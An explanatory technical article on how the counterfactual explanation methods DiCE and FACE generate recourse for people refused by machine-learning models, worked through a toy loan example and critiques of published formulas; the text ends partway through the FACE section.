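# DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE: how three counterfactual explanation generators produce recourse and what each assumes about the data

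## Recourse, counterfactuals and realistic data

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated decision to go in a person's favour. Banks, employers and insurers use machine-learning models to sort applicants, and a rejected applicant may want to know why and what to do about it. Researchers call a counterfactual explanation algorithmic recourse when it is offered as advice on what to do. The field is young, but *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) already listed more than fifty technical papers.

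DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE are three widely used methods for generating counterfactuals. DiCE, from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), jointly optimises a varied set of synthetic profiles. FACE, from Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues' *FACE* (2019), finds a short path through existing records to one that the model approves. C-CHVAE, from Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci's *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2020), uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records into short codes and rebuilds them from those codes. It searches the space of these codes, called the latent space. All three methods appeared as preprints in 2019 and at conferences in the first four months of 2020. They respond to a 2017 method that looks for the nearest favourable profile,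 and FACE and C-CHVAE were developed largely because that profile may be one that no real person has.

### A refused loan

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class based on a list of facts about the case, called its features. A lender's classifier has two classes, approve and refuse. Most classifiers compute a score from the features and choose the class by checking whether the score passes a threshold.

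Take a lender that records two features, the years an applicant has spent in their present job and their income in tens of thousands of dollars. Its model computes

$$s = \text{income} - 5$$

and approves when the score is above zero. The score is a logit, meaning the model's raw output before any conversion into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and a logit of −2 to about 0.12. Years in the job do not enter the score at all, although the lender has them on file.

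An applicant with one year in the job and an income of 30,000 dollars, written (1, 3), scores −2, and the lender rejects the application. The lender holds six other records.

| Years in job, income | Score | Decision | Straight-line distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −2 | refuse | 2.0 |
| (5, 3.5) | −1.5 | refuse | 4.0 |
| (7, 4.5) | −0.5 | refuse | 6.2 |
| (8, 6) | 1 | approve | 7.6 |
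| (8, 8) | 3 | approve | 8.6 |
| (3, 8) | 3 | approve | 5.4 |

The applicant's feature values, (1, 3), are the factual. A counterfactual is any altered set of values that the same model approves, so every point with an income above 5 is one, including (1, 5.1) and (40, 900). Recourse is a counterfactual offered to the applicant as advice, which rules out many of these points. US federal law requires lenders to send people they refuse an "adverse action notice" with the principal reason. But *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) points out that such a notice may contain nothing a person can act on. "Income too low" is true of this applicant but leaves out how much would be enough. The paper proposes adding a list of exact changes that would reverse the decision, such as going from five credit cards to three. This advice assumes that the lender will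 still be using the same model when the person reapplies.

Some changes are no use as advice because a person cannot make them. An immutable feature is one that recourse may not change, such as race or birthplace. Ustun and colleagues formally define a feature as immutable if the set of changes open to a person on that feature contains only zero. Other features can change in only one direction, such as education, since a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose it. Some can change only indirectly. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which people cannot set themselves but which may rise if they do things like pay their debts on time. Years in a job are also awkward, because they increase only as time passes and drop to zero if the person leaves.

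Researchers grade counterfactuals on several properties. Validity is the share of the profiles a method returns that the model classifies favourably. It can be below 100% because a search can stop short of the threshold. Proximity is closeness to the factual under some stated distance. Sparsity concerns the number of features changed, but a higher score means fewer changes in some papers and more in others. For the loan applicant, (1, 5.1) does very well on all three.

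### The nearest approval

The standard way of finding such a point comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their own illustration was also a loan: the bank refused a person with an income of £30,000, and would have lent to the same person with £45,000. To compute the second figure they hold the trained model fixed and search over possible inputs:

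$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the factual, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f the model's output, y′ the output the person would like, and d a distance. The first term is a prediction loss, which is large while the model's output is far from the target. The second grows as the candidate moves away from the factual. The weight λ settles how much of one is worth how much of the other. In practice the programmer finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. (Poyiadzi and colleagues reprint the objective with λ on the distance term instead. Raising λ would then drag the answer back towards the factual, so the original placement is the one that fits the procedure.)

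For the distance Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of feature k, that is, the median gap between people's values and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person and expensive in one that hardly varies. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to produce answers that change few features, which makes them easier to explain.

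The loan is simple enough to solve by hand. Over all seven records the MAD is 2 for years and 1.5 for income. Let the target be a score of 0.1, a little over the threshold. Changing the years adds to the distance and does nothing for the score, so the best candidate leaves them at 1. Only the income, m, remains to be chosen, and the quantity to minimise is

$$\lambda\,(m-5.1)^2 + \frac{m-3}{1.5}$$

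which is smallest at m = 5.1 − 1/(3λ). With λ = 1 the income comes out at about 4.77, which the model still refuses, so this candidate is invalid. With λ = 10 it is about 5.07, and the model approves. The advice is to stay put and earn some 20,000 dollars more. Any of the usual distances would lead to the same place, just above (1, 5), because income alone moves the score. Restarting the search from random points, which Wachter and colleagues recommend both to avoid poor solutions and to collect several different ones, changes nothing here either, since this objective has only one minimum.

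### Where no record exists

No record in the lender's files resembles (1, 5). Apart from the isolated (3, 8), the records form a band in which income rises with time in the job, from the applicant's own (1, 3) through (3, 3), (5, 3.5), (7, 4.5) and (8, 6) to (8, 8). Consecutive records in the band are at most about 2.2 apart. The density at a point is roughly how many records lie in a small region around it. The data manifold is the region, often thin or curved, where real records concentrate, which here is the band. Plausibility is how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real records, and (1, 5) fits it badly. The nearest record other than the applicant's own is (3, 3), which is 2.8 away and which the model rejects. The nearest approved record is (3, 8), which is 3.6 away and has no neighbour within 4.9.

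The difficulty would remain with more data, although seven points are too few to estimate a density from. The objective above uses the records only to compute the MAD weights, and each weight depends on a single feature. Shuffling the incomes among the other six people would change neither the weights nor the answer. The formula therefore cannot account for which combinations of years and income occur together. Capping each feature at the range seen in the data, as Wachter and colleagues do in an example on diabetes risk, does not help, because the years in the records run from 1 to 8 and the incomes from 3 to 8, so (1, 5) is inside both ranges.

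Wachter and colleagues ran into a cruder version of this problem. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted codes, the counterfactuals included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The MAD-weighted distance fixed this by changing the exam score and leaving the grade average alone. For the two black students in the table, however, the counterfactual still included being white. That is good evidence that the model's output depends on race, but it is useless as recourse. No choice of distance weights changes that, so the programmer has to declare race immutable.

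They were aware of the general problem. They discuss images that fool a classifier after a tiny alteration, apparently because the altered images fall just outside the space of real images, and remark that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original input.

Poyiadzi and colleagues turned this remark into an objection with two parts. First, if the data contain nobody like the counterfactual, there is little reason to think anybody can reach it. Second, classifiers tend to be less reliable where training data are sparse, especially close to the decision boundary, and the nearest counterfactual lies on that boundary more or less by construction. An applicant might follow the advice, get the loan and then default. Asking for a higher score does not remove the risk, because a point can be well clear of the boundary and still lie in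 an empty region, as one does in their illustration.

The drawing only illustrates the effect, but others have since looked for it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) gives a procedure for checking whether a path connects a counterfactual to real training data. Its tests showed that methods using only the model risk returning counterfactuals without such a path. In *CEL*, a recent benchmark, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) still give this problem as the reason for the field's later development, saying that validity and proximity alone often lead to unrealistic explanations.

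Another reason to distrust (1, 5) as advice is that income depends on tenure, so a method that treats the two as independent underestimates the effort the change will take. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) make this point with almost the same pair of features in *CARLA*, a software library for comparing methods. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, the paper on a package for the statistical language R, go further and argue that counterfactuals without causal knowledge are in general not suitable for recourse, though they may hint at a direction. The applicant could perhaps reach 50,000 dollars by changing employer, but that would reset the years to zero. The reset would not affect this model's decision, but a model that used tenure might count it against the applicant.

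Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating features as independent, and defended the choice. They intended counterfactuals partly as a way for people to check their data for mistakes. If a clerk typed 3 where the form had 5, the counterfactual (1, 5) shows which number to correct, whether or not such earners are common. They also thought an accurate causal model would be too hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. I think both replies hold for counterfactuals used as explanations, but they are much weaker for recourse, where a person has to attain the profile the counterfactual describes.

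### Plausible is not the same as reachable

Karimi and colleagues distinguish three versions of plausibility. The loosest requires only that each feature take an admissible value, and (1, 5) passes. Another requires the whole profile to be likely under the data distribution, and (1, 5) fails. The third requires a profile to be in the data set or close to a typical example from it. A rule that accepted any existing record would admit (3, 8), which is real but an outlier, so using real records does not by itself guarantee a dense neighbourhood.

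In the C-CHVAE paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of an invented applicant, aged 22 and without a college degree, who has been refused. Either of two suggestions would reverse the refusal. The first is to cut her credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 dollars and raise her savings from 200 to 600. The second is to raise her monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 dollars and reduce her loans elsewhere from five to two. By their measure, the first moves her a total of 40 percentile points within the population and the second moves her 75. Only the second makes her an outlier.

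Yet a profile can be plausible and still be out of reach for the person seeking recourse. Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States refuses a visa for a conference. Many students with the same field and record but a different birthplace get one. Their profile is plausible, but this student cannot adopt it. Conversely, a series of feasible steps can lead to a profile so unusual that the model has little data on which to base a prediction. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) notes that density helps to verify that a profile could belong to some observed person, whereas recourse has to be achievable for a specific person. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) therefore leave plausibility out of their definition of recourse. They require recourse to respect immutable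 features and known causal constraints, stay close to the original profile, and change few features. They treat realism as desirable but not required.

Plausibility is an extra requirement, and meeting it can mean a larger change for the applicant. In the experiments of *PAR* (2026), on three data sets about income and credit, more plausible counterfactuals were often farther from the original record, whichever method produced them. In the loan example, the nearest approved record on the band is (8, 6), which is 7.6 from the applicant, although a change of 2 is enough for approval. Reaching that record would take seven more years in the same job.

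## DiCE: optimising several different counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual can be useless to a person for reasons the lender does not know. One applicant cannot change employer but could pay off a debt, and another is in the opposite position. Mothilal and colleagues therefore return a set of k counterfactuals, in the hope that the person can act on at least one. Restarting Wachter and colleagues' search from random points may not produce a varied set, and on the refused loan it does not. DiCE instead searches for all k profiles together and includes the differences between them in its objective. The 2020 paper left it to later studies to test whether people decide better with a varied set.

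### The joint loss

The algorithm starts from k random profiles. They need to differ, because the loss treats all candidates alike: two identical profiles would receive identical adjustments at every step and never separate. The loss, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)\;-\;\lambda_2\det(K)$$

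where x is the factual, c₁ to c_k are the candidates, f is the model and y the favourable class. The first two terms are Wachter and colleagues' prediction loss and distance, averaged over the candidates. The third, which is new, is a score for how much the candidates differ from one another, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a grid of values and comparing the resulting proximity and diversity. They use the same weights for every user because they thought it problematic to generate different users' counterfactuals under different settings. Unlike Wachter and colleagues' procedure, DiCE does not keep raising a weight until the model gives the desired prediction, so its loss does not guarantee a valid counterfactual.

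For the prediction loss they use a hinge loss:

$$\text{yloss}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-z\cdot\text{logit}(f(c))\bigr)$$

Here z is 1 if the favourable class is coded 1, and −1 if it is coded 0. When the favourable class is 1, the penalty shrinks steadily as the logit rises and disappears once the logit reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. A squared or absolute error would keep falling as the probability approached 1, so it would push candidates deep into the approved region and lead to larger changes than the person needs. The hinge loss also leads to somewhat larger changes than needed, because the model already approves at a logit of 0.

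DiCE measures distance separately for continuous and categorical features. For continuous features, it uses Wachter and colleagues' MAD-weighted distance, averaged over the features instead of summed. For categorical features, such as occupation, it uses the fraction that differ. Mothilal and colleagues considered using the frequency of each category instead, but rejected the idea because frequency is a poor measure of effort, since a new degree is hard to obtain however many people have one.

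The same objection applies to the MAD, which measures how much people vary, not how hard it is for one person to change. InterpretML's guide to the DiCE software, *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, gives an example from Adult-Income, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns over 50,000 dollars. The default weights penalise a change in age about seven times as much as a change of category, and a change in weekly hours about three times as much as a change in age. The guide says this "may sound odd", since nobody can change their age. But giving both features a weight of 1 worked worse, because most of the counterfactuals then pushed age and hours to the ends of their ranges (17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours). Users can supply their own weights, and probably should if they are using DiCE for recourse.

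### How a determinant measures variety

The diversity score comes from determinantal point processes (DPPs), probability models that favour subsets of dissimilar items. DiCE uses only the determinant from them. It fills a k-by-k matrix K with the similarities between candidates,

$$K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

so that identical candidates have similarity 1 and distant ones have similarity near 0. With two candidates a distance d apart, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and 1/(1+d) in the other two cells, and

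$$\det(K)=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

The determinant is 0 at d = 0, 0.75 at d = 1, and 0.9375 at d = 3. The first unit of separation raises it four times as much as the next two together, and it never exceeds 1. This keeps the diversity term from pushing candidates endlessly apart.

With three or more candidates, the determinant behaves differently from a plain average of distances. Suppose two candidates coincide and a third lies far away. The average distance between pairs is large, but the determinant is 0, because two rows of the matrix are the same. A set therefore scores well only if every member differs from every other. The score also depends on the size of the set: three candidates, each at distance 1 from the others, have a determinant of 0.5, against 0.75 for two. (An exact zero can cause numerical trouble, so Mothilal and colleagues add tiny random amounts to the diagonal.)

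In practice the score is often close to its maximum. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) reports average determinants between 0.886 and 0.989 for sets of five DiCE counterfactuals on four data sets. The paper adds up the differences across features instead of averaging them, which makes all distances larger and the determinants higher. Small gaps between methods on this score can therefore correspond to quite large differences in how spread out the profiles are.

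### Descent, rounding and restoration

Gradient descent improves the random profiles in small steps. At each step the program works out whether slightly increasing each feature of each profile would raise or lower the loss, then moves the value in the direction that lowers it. This requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network or logistic regression. For other models, InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists random, genetic and KD-tree searches. Mothilal and colleagues stop the descent when the loss has settled and the profiles are valid, or after 5,000 steps. The loss can have several local minima, so a run may end in a poor one.

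Users can restrict the search in two ways. They can set a permitted range for a feature, called a box constraint, such as an income of at most 200,000 dollars. They can also name the features that may vary, which freezes the rest. The software, published by the open-source project InterpretML, moves any out-of-range value back to the nearest limit after each step and keeps frozen features fixed by setting their gradients to zero. By default, the ranges are those seen in the training data and every feature can vary, including race and sex.

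Gradient descent works with continuous numbers, so DiCE one-hot encodes categorical features, giving each category its own column. If the columns stand for owning, mortgaging and renting a home, a tenant is (0, 0, 1). During the search, DiCE lets each column take any value between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty when the columns for one feature do not sum to 1. Values such as (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) avoid the penalty without matching any single category, so at the end DiCE picks the category with the largest value, here owning.

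Rounding a profile can change the model's decision from approval to refusal, so the published code tests rounded copies before it stops. It also keeps the best fully valid set found during the search, and uses that set if the final one contains a refused profile.

DiCE's loss does not include the number of features changed. Mothilal and colleagues left it out because it is non-convex. The count jumps when a value leaves its original setting and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Instead, after the search, they reverse small changes to continuous features one at a time for as long as the model still gives the desired outcome. A change is small if it is below a threshold, the lesser of the feature's MAD and the tenth percentile of people's non-zero distances from the median. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* starts with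 the features that have the largest thresholds and moves each value back towards its original value by a linear or binary search. This step leaves categorical features unchanged, along with any large change, even one that does not affect the decision.

The software differs from the paper in a few other ways. By default, its gradient version starts near the factual, with each successive candidate 0.01 further along every scaled feature. It also sums the differences across features in the matrix K but averages them in the distance term, and it counts a change of category as 2 because two columns change. The general function that users call accepts weights for distance and diversity, but the published code does not pass them to the PyTorch search, which uses its own defaults of 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity.

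### Two answers to the refused loan

The loan example uses k = 2, both MADs set to 1 for simplicity, and a distance averaged over the two features. The score is income minus 5, so the hinge loss for a candidate with income m is max(0, 6 − m). Raising one candidate's income by one unit (10,000 dollars) lowers the averaged hinge loss by 1/2 and raises the weighted distance by only 1/8. Both incomes therefore rise to 6, past the boundary at 5. The hinge loss is zero at 6, so raising income further doesn't reduce it.

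Without the diversity term both candidates would finish at (1, 6), with a loss of 0.75. Now let the second candidate have t more years in the job than the first. The loss becomes

$$L(t)=0.75+\frac{t}{8}-\left[1-\frac{1}{(1+t/2)^2}\right]$$

and its derivative is

$$L'(t)=\frac{1}{8}-\frac{1}{(1+t/2)^3}$$

This is zero when 1 + t/2 = 2, so the best separation is t = 2. The two counterfactuals are (1, 6) and (3, 6), their determinant is 0.75, and the loss has fallen to 0.25. (With the software's summed distance in K, the best separation would be about 1.5 years.)

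The pair (1, 6) and (1, 8) also has a loss of 0.25, as does the pair (2, 6) and (1, 7), because an extra year and an extra 10,000 dollars add the same distance and contribute the same to the determinant. The search's starting point determines which pair it finds. Without a box constraint, even (−1, 6) would be as good a partner for (1, 6) as (3, 6) is.

The second profile, (3, 6), adds no useful advice. The model ignores years in the job, so the applicant would need the same income as in the first profile and would wait two years for no benefit. Freezing the years leaves (1, 6) and (1, 8), and the second requires an income 20,000 dollars higher than the first. The determinant rewards any difference between profiles, whether or not it matters to the decision. The restoration step does not help, because the threshold cannot exceed the MAD of 1 and both the two-year wait and the income rise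 are larger than that. The example puts DiCE at a disadvantage, since a model that depends on one feature offers only one route to approval. If the model also used debt, DiCE might well have returned one profile with a higher income and another with a smaller debt.

The choice of weights can also make a counterfactual invalid. In the software guide's Adult-Income example, raising λ₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the counterfactuals closer to the factual and makes them less varied. In the loan example, the same change makes the distance penalty so large that the lowest-loss way to separate the candidates is to let one fall short of the threshold. The minimum is at (1, 6) and (1, 4), and the lender refuses the second. The code has safeguards for such cases, which minimising the loss alone does not prevent.

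Neither (1, 6) nor (3, 6) resembles a typical record. The closest record to (3, 6) is the isolated (3, 8), and the band of ordinary applicants passes well below both points. DiCE uses the records to compute each feature's range and MAD but otherwise varies each feature independently, so it inherits this problem from Wachter and colleagues' method.

### The original experiments

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets: Adult-Income; loans made between 2007 and 2011 by LendingClub, an online peer-to-peer lender; German-Credit, which records a bank's borrowers; and COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to study predictions of reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer on each data set, and generated counterfactuals for 500 random people from the test data. The networks were only moderately accurate, scoring between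 66% and 82% on the test data.

For the neural networks, they compared DiCE with three simpler procedures. The first generates a single counterfactual using Wachter and colleagues' method, the second repeats that search from k random starting points, and the third uses DiCE's loss with λ₂ set to 0. For the logistic regressions, they compared it with Russell's method, which uses integer programming to find varied counterfactuals for linear models.

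Nearly 100% of DiCE's profiles were valid at every k tested, up to ten. Only unique profiles counted, and the simpler procedures fell behind on this measure as k grew. On COMPAS, which has a single continuous feature, none of them produced more than six counterfactuals for any person. At k = 10 on LendingClub, the average distance between pairs of DiCE's counterfactuals, measured on their continuous features, was up to eleven times that of the simpler procedures. This result was not automatic, because the loss uses a determinant rather than that average, but a large gap is to be expected against methods that make no attempt at variety.

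Because DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied, they were also farther from the factual than those of the simpler procedures, by up to about 30% on the categorical measure. Undoing small changes brought the continuous features somewhat closer to the factual, but the counterfactuals in a set then differed from one another in fewer features. Compared with Russell's method, however, DiCE produced sets that were both more varied and closer to the factual on Adult-Income and LendingClub.

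The paper's examples show how varied the counterfactuals can be. In one, the factual is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week in a service job, and the model predicts that she earns at most 50,000 dollars. One of her four counterfactuals is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree, and another is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. Three of the four are married, probably because married people in the data tend to earn more. For an African-American defendant in COMPAS, changing only race, to Caucasian, reversed the prediction. Like the change of race in the law school example, this may reveal bias but is no use as advice, and Mothilal and colleagues expect users to freeze such features.

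They also tested whether the examples convey how the model behaves near a person. They used a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for a human reader, trained only on the factual and the k counterfactuals. It gives any new profile the class of the closest training example. They then drew 1,000 random profiles from each of the spheres with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 MADs around the factual, and checked how often the classifier's predictions matched the model's. They compared the results with those of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to 5,000 samples around it.

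They scored both on the favourable class with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted approvals that are right) and recall (the share of actual approvals found). On Adult-Income, with four counterfactuals and the smallest sphere, DiCE's examples gave an F1 of 0.44 and LIME gave 0.19. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings. The exception was LendingClub with ten counterfactuals and the smallest sphere, where DiCE scored below LIME because its recall was low, although its precision was 0.61 and LIME's was 0.19.

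A handful of examples can compete with a model fitted to thousands of points, which is impressive, but this is weak evidence for the value of diversity because the simpler procedures generally reached a similar F1, except on LendingClub. DiCE's clearest advantage was that it could still supply enough distinct, valid examples when k was large. Using a nearest-neighbour classifier to stand in for a reader is also generous, because a reader may not weigh eight or twenty features consistently.

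### Removing and repairing impossible profiles

DiCE varies features independently, so it can produce a counterfactual in which someone gains a doctorate but is no older. Mothilal and colleagues propose a filter based on causal knowledge. The user lists pairs of features where one affects the other, and the direction of each effect. The filter then discards any counterfactual that changes the cause without the required change in its effect. They tried two rules on Adult-Income, one requiring age to increase with education and the other preventing anyone from losing a degree.

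Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the level of education, and more than a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had a master's, doctorate or professional degree, up to half of the counterfactuals suggested a lower one. Two obvious rules about education were therefore enough to remove roughly a quarter of DiCE's counterfactuals. The filter does not replace what it removes, so a person who asked for four options may receive two. Even with a rule that more years in the job bring a higher income, the filter would not have removed (1, 6) from the loan example, because it looks for changes in the cause and (1, 6) changes only the effect, income.

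Asael and colleagues repair implausible suggestions instead of filtering them out. They use denial constraints, which are database rules that forbid certain combinations of values. One of their rules for New York property says that if one home has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type, it cannot have less floor space. The model valued one small Manhattan flat below a million dollars, and DiCE suggested enlarging it to 1,750 square feet while keeping one bedroom and one bathroom. The records included a flat with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 704 square feet, so the repair step cut the suggestion to 704. The model then valued the flat below a million again, and the algorithm reran DiCE from the repaired profile.

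Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's original counterfactuals broke at least one constraint, depending on the data set, but none did after the repairs. The average distance from the factual rose by less than 10% on two data sets and by about 31% on census data, but fell by more than a third on the property data. The determinant fell by at most 7%. These are averages over only ten factuals per data set, repeated ten times. The violation rates also need some caution because an algorithm mined most of the rules from the data, and a rule that holds without exception in one data set may exclude some real people outside it. For example, a one-bedroom flat of 1,750 square feet seems unusual rather than impossible.

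Other work changes the loss to steer the search away from unrealistic profiles. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) keeps the determinant and adds two terms, one for the number of features changed and one for plausibility. It also lets users declare that a feature, such as age, may only increase, and it adds random noise to restart a search that has settled on a poor answer. As printed, though, neither new term guides gradient descent as intended. The count of changed features has zero gradient almost everywhere. The plausibility term rescales the distances to the nearest records by their own minimum and maximum, which removes how far away the records are. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 give the same value, about 0.5, as three at distances 11, 12 and 13.

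Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, avoid the first difficulty by not using gradient descent. Their method, DANCE, uses a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which proposes new candidates based on which earlier ones scored well, so it can handle a discontinuous term. DANCE also penalises profiles that break the relationships in a graph of the features, which an expert can supply or an algorithm can learn from the data. It finds the counterfactuals one at a time, comparing each new one with those already chosen.

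On 140 data sets, DANCE did significantly better than the other methods on plausibility and on the number of features changed, but its sets of counterfactuals were significantly less diverse than DiCE's. DANCE had an advantage on plausibility because the score was the same quantity it minimises. The loss of diversity is more informative than the plausibility result because DANCE, like DiCE, optimises a determinant. If features depend strongly on one another, there are fewer ways to change a profile and keep it realistic.

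Expert knowledge can also be about the reader rather than the data. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, start from the words people use to describe a feature's values, such as a short, medium or long delay. A change that stays within one word may reverse the model's decision, but the reader may not see it as a change. Their variant, DiCE_f, replaces the distance in DiCE's loss with the distance between positions on this verbal scale. For flights that a model predicted would be late, every change altered the verbal description in only 30.8% of DiCE's counterfactuals, compared with all of DiCE_f's, as its design ensures. Counterfactuals from both methods typically changed five features, so DiCE_f did not achieve this by changing more of them.

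### DiCE-Extended

A counterfactual is also poor advice if a slight deviation from it loses the approval. Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, add a fourth term to the loss to make the profiles more robust, with a weight of 0.4, and leave the weights for distance and diversity at 0.5 and 1. The term uses the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, a measure of overlap whose name has no connection with DiCE:

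$$\frac{2\,|c\cap c'|}{|c|+|c'|}$$

Here c is the set of counterfactuals and c′ is a copy with a little random noise added. The program converts both to zeros and ones before comparing them. The stated aim is stability when the factual changes slightly, but the formula perturbs the counterfactuals and never recomputes them for a slightly different person. It also doesn't check whether the model still predicts approval for the noisy copy.

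They compared the two versions on the same four data sets as the 2020 paper, with random forests and with neural networks in two software frameworks. Validity rose in ten of the twelve combinations. With PyTorch, it rose from 0.89 to 0.97 on Adult-Income and from 0.18 to 0.58 on COMPAS. On German-Credit, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45 with the random forest and barely changed with PyTorch.

It is doubtful that the new term caused these gains. When Bakir and colleagues varied its weight between 0 and 1, the measured robustness changed by only about 0.0003. Their figures for ordinary DiCE, which range from 0.18 to 0.89, are also hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which Mothilal and colleagues found almost every profile valid on the same data sets. The models differ, and the random forests cannot have used gradient descent, but the neural networks could have. Because the baseline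 is so far below the published one, the improvement may come as much from how the searches ran as from the extra term.

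## FACE: finding the shortest path through existing records

Every counterfactual that FACE returns is a record the lender already holds. Such a record can still be an outlier, like (3, 8), so Poyiadzi and colleagues also look for a chain of records that leads from the applicant to the target in small steps, through regions with plenty of data. The whole change is more likely to be possible if many people have been at each point along the way. FACE picks the chain with the lowest total weight, which increases with the chain's length and decreases with the density of the data around it.

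### Length weighted by density

Let γ be a path from the factual to a target, with γ(t) the position reached at t. Its cost is a line integral, a sum over infinitely many tiny pieces of the path:

$$D_f(\gamma)=\int f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,|\gamma'(t)|\,dt$$

Here p is the density of the data, |γ′(t)|dt is the length of a tiny piece of the path, and f turns the density into a weight per unit of length. If f is always 1, the weighted length is the ordinary length of the path. If f falls as density rises, a long route through a dense region can have a smaller weighted length than a shortcut through an empty one.

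In their main experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues weight each unit of path length by f(p) = −log p, where p is the density. The weight is 2.3 at a density of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, so a detour through the denser region has the lower total weight if it is less than twice as long as the direct route. The effect of density depends on the units, though. If both features of a two-dimensional data set are rescaled so that every distance becomes ten times larger, the densities fall to 0.001 and 0.0001 and the weights rise to 6.9 and 9.2. The detour then has the lower total weight only if it is less than a third longer. The weight is also negative wherever the density exceeds 1, which is possible for a probability density. The published pseudocode avoids this by assuming an estimator whose output lies between 0 and 1.

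A computer can approximate the integral by cutting the path into short straight segments, multiplying the length of each by the price at its midpoint, and adding up the results:

$$\sum_i f\!\left(p\!\left(\frac{x_{i-1}+x_i}{2}\right)\right)\,\lVert x_i-x_{i-1}\rVert$$

The sum approaches the integral as the segments get shorter. FACE uses records as the endpoints of the segments, which turns the problem into finding the shortest path in a graph. Each record is a node, an edge joins two records if they are no more than a distance ε apart, and the edge's weight is the corresponding term of the sum.

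### Three ways to weight an edge

The true density is unknown, so FACE has to estimate it to compute the weights. A kernel density estimator places a small bump on every record and adds the bumps. Sajama and Orlitsky (2005), in *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics*, proved that the shortest path through a suitable graph of samples converges to the true density-based distance as the sample grows.

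The other two versions of FACE estimate density from the length of the edge, because neighbouring records lie close together where data are dense. If a record's k-th nearest neighbour is at distance R, a ball of radius R around the record holds about k of the N records. In d dimensions the ball's volume is η_d R^d, where η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the density is roughly k/(N η_d R^d). The k-nearest-neighbour version joins each record to its k nearest neighbours and sets R in this estimate to the edge's length. The ε-graph version joins every pair of records within distance ε and uses the ratio ε^d/R^d instead, where R is again the edge's length.

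The formulas in the FACE paper differ from these:

| Version | Stand-in for density, as printed | With the power of d restored |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | estimate at the edge's midpoint | unchanged |
| k-nearest-neighbour graph | k / (N η_d R) | k / (N η_d R^d) |
| ε-graph | ε^d / R | ε^d / R^d |

The missing power appears to be a mistake. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, include it in their version of the k-nearest-neighbour weight, and the units are consistent only when it is present. Without it, rescaling all the features would change the ε-graph's ratio. With −log as the weight function, the mistake gives long edges too little weight. In data with 20 features, doubling an edge's length should add about 13.9 to its weight per unit of length, but the printed formula adds only 0.7. Poyiadzi and colleagues also credit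 Sajama and Orlitsky with the weights that avoid density estimation. Alamgir and von Luxburg say that Sajama and Orlitsky used an explicit density estimate, and they present the neighbour-based weight as their own result.

Restoring the power leaves another problem, because the theorem behind the neighbour-based weight requires weights that rise with density, while FACE needs weights that fall. On an ε-graph, no edge length R exceeds ε, so the ratio ε^d/R^d is at least 1 and its negative logarithm is at most 0. Every edge weight is therefore zero or negative. There is then no shortest path, since going back and forth along a negative edge lowers the total forever. The formula as printed has the same defect for any edge shorter than ε^d, which includes every edge in the paper's two-dimensional example with ε = 1. The code that drew the ε-graph figures presumably departs from the printed formula.

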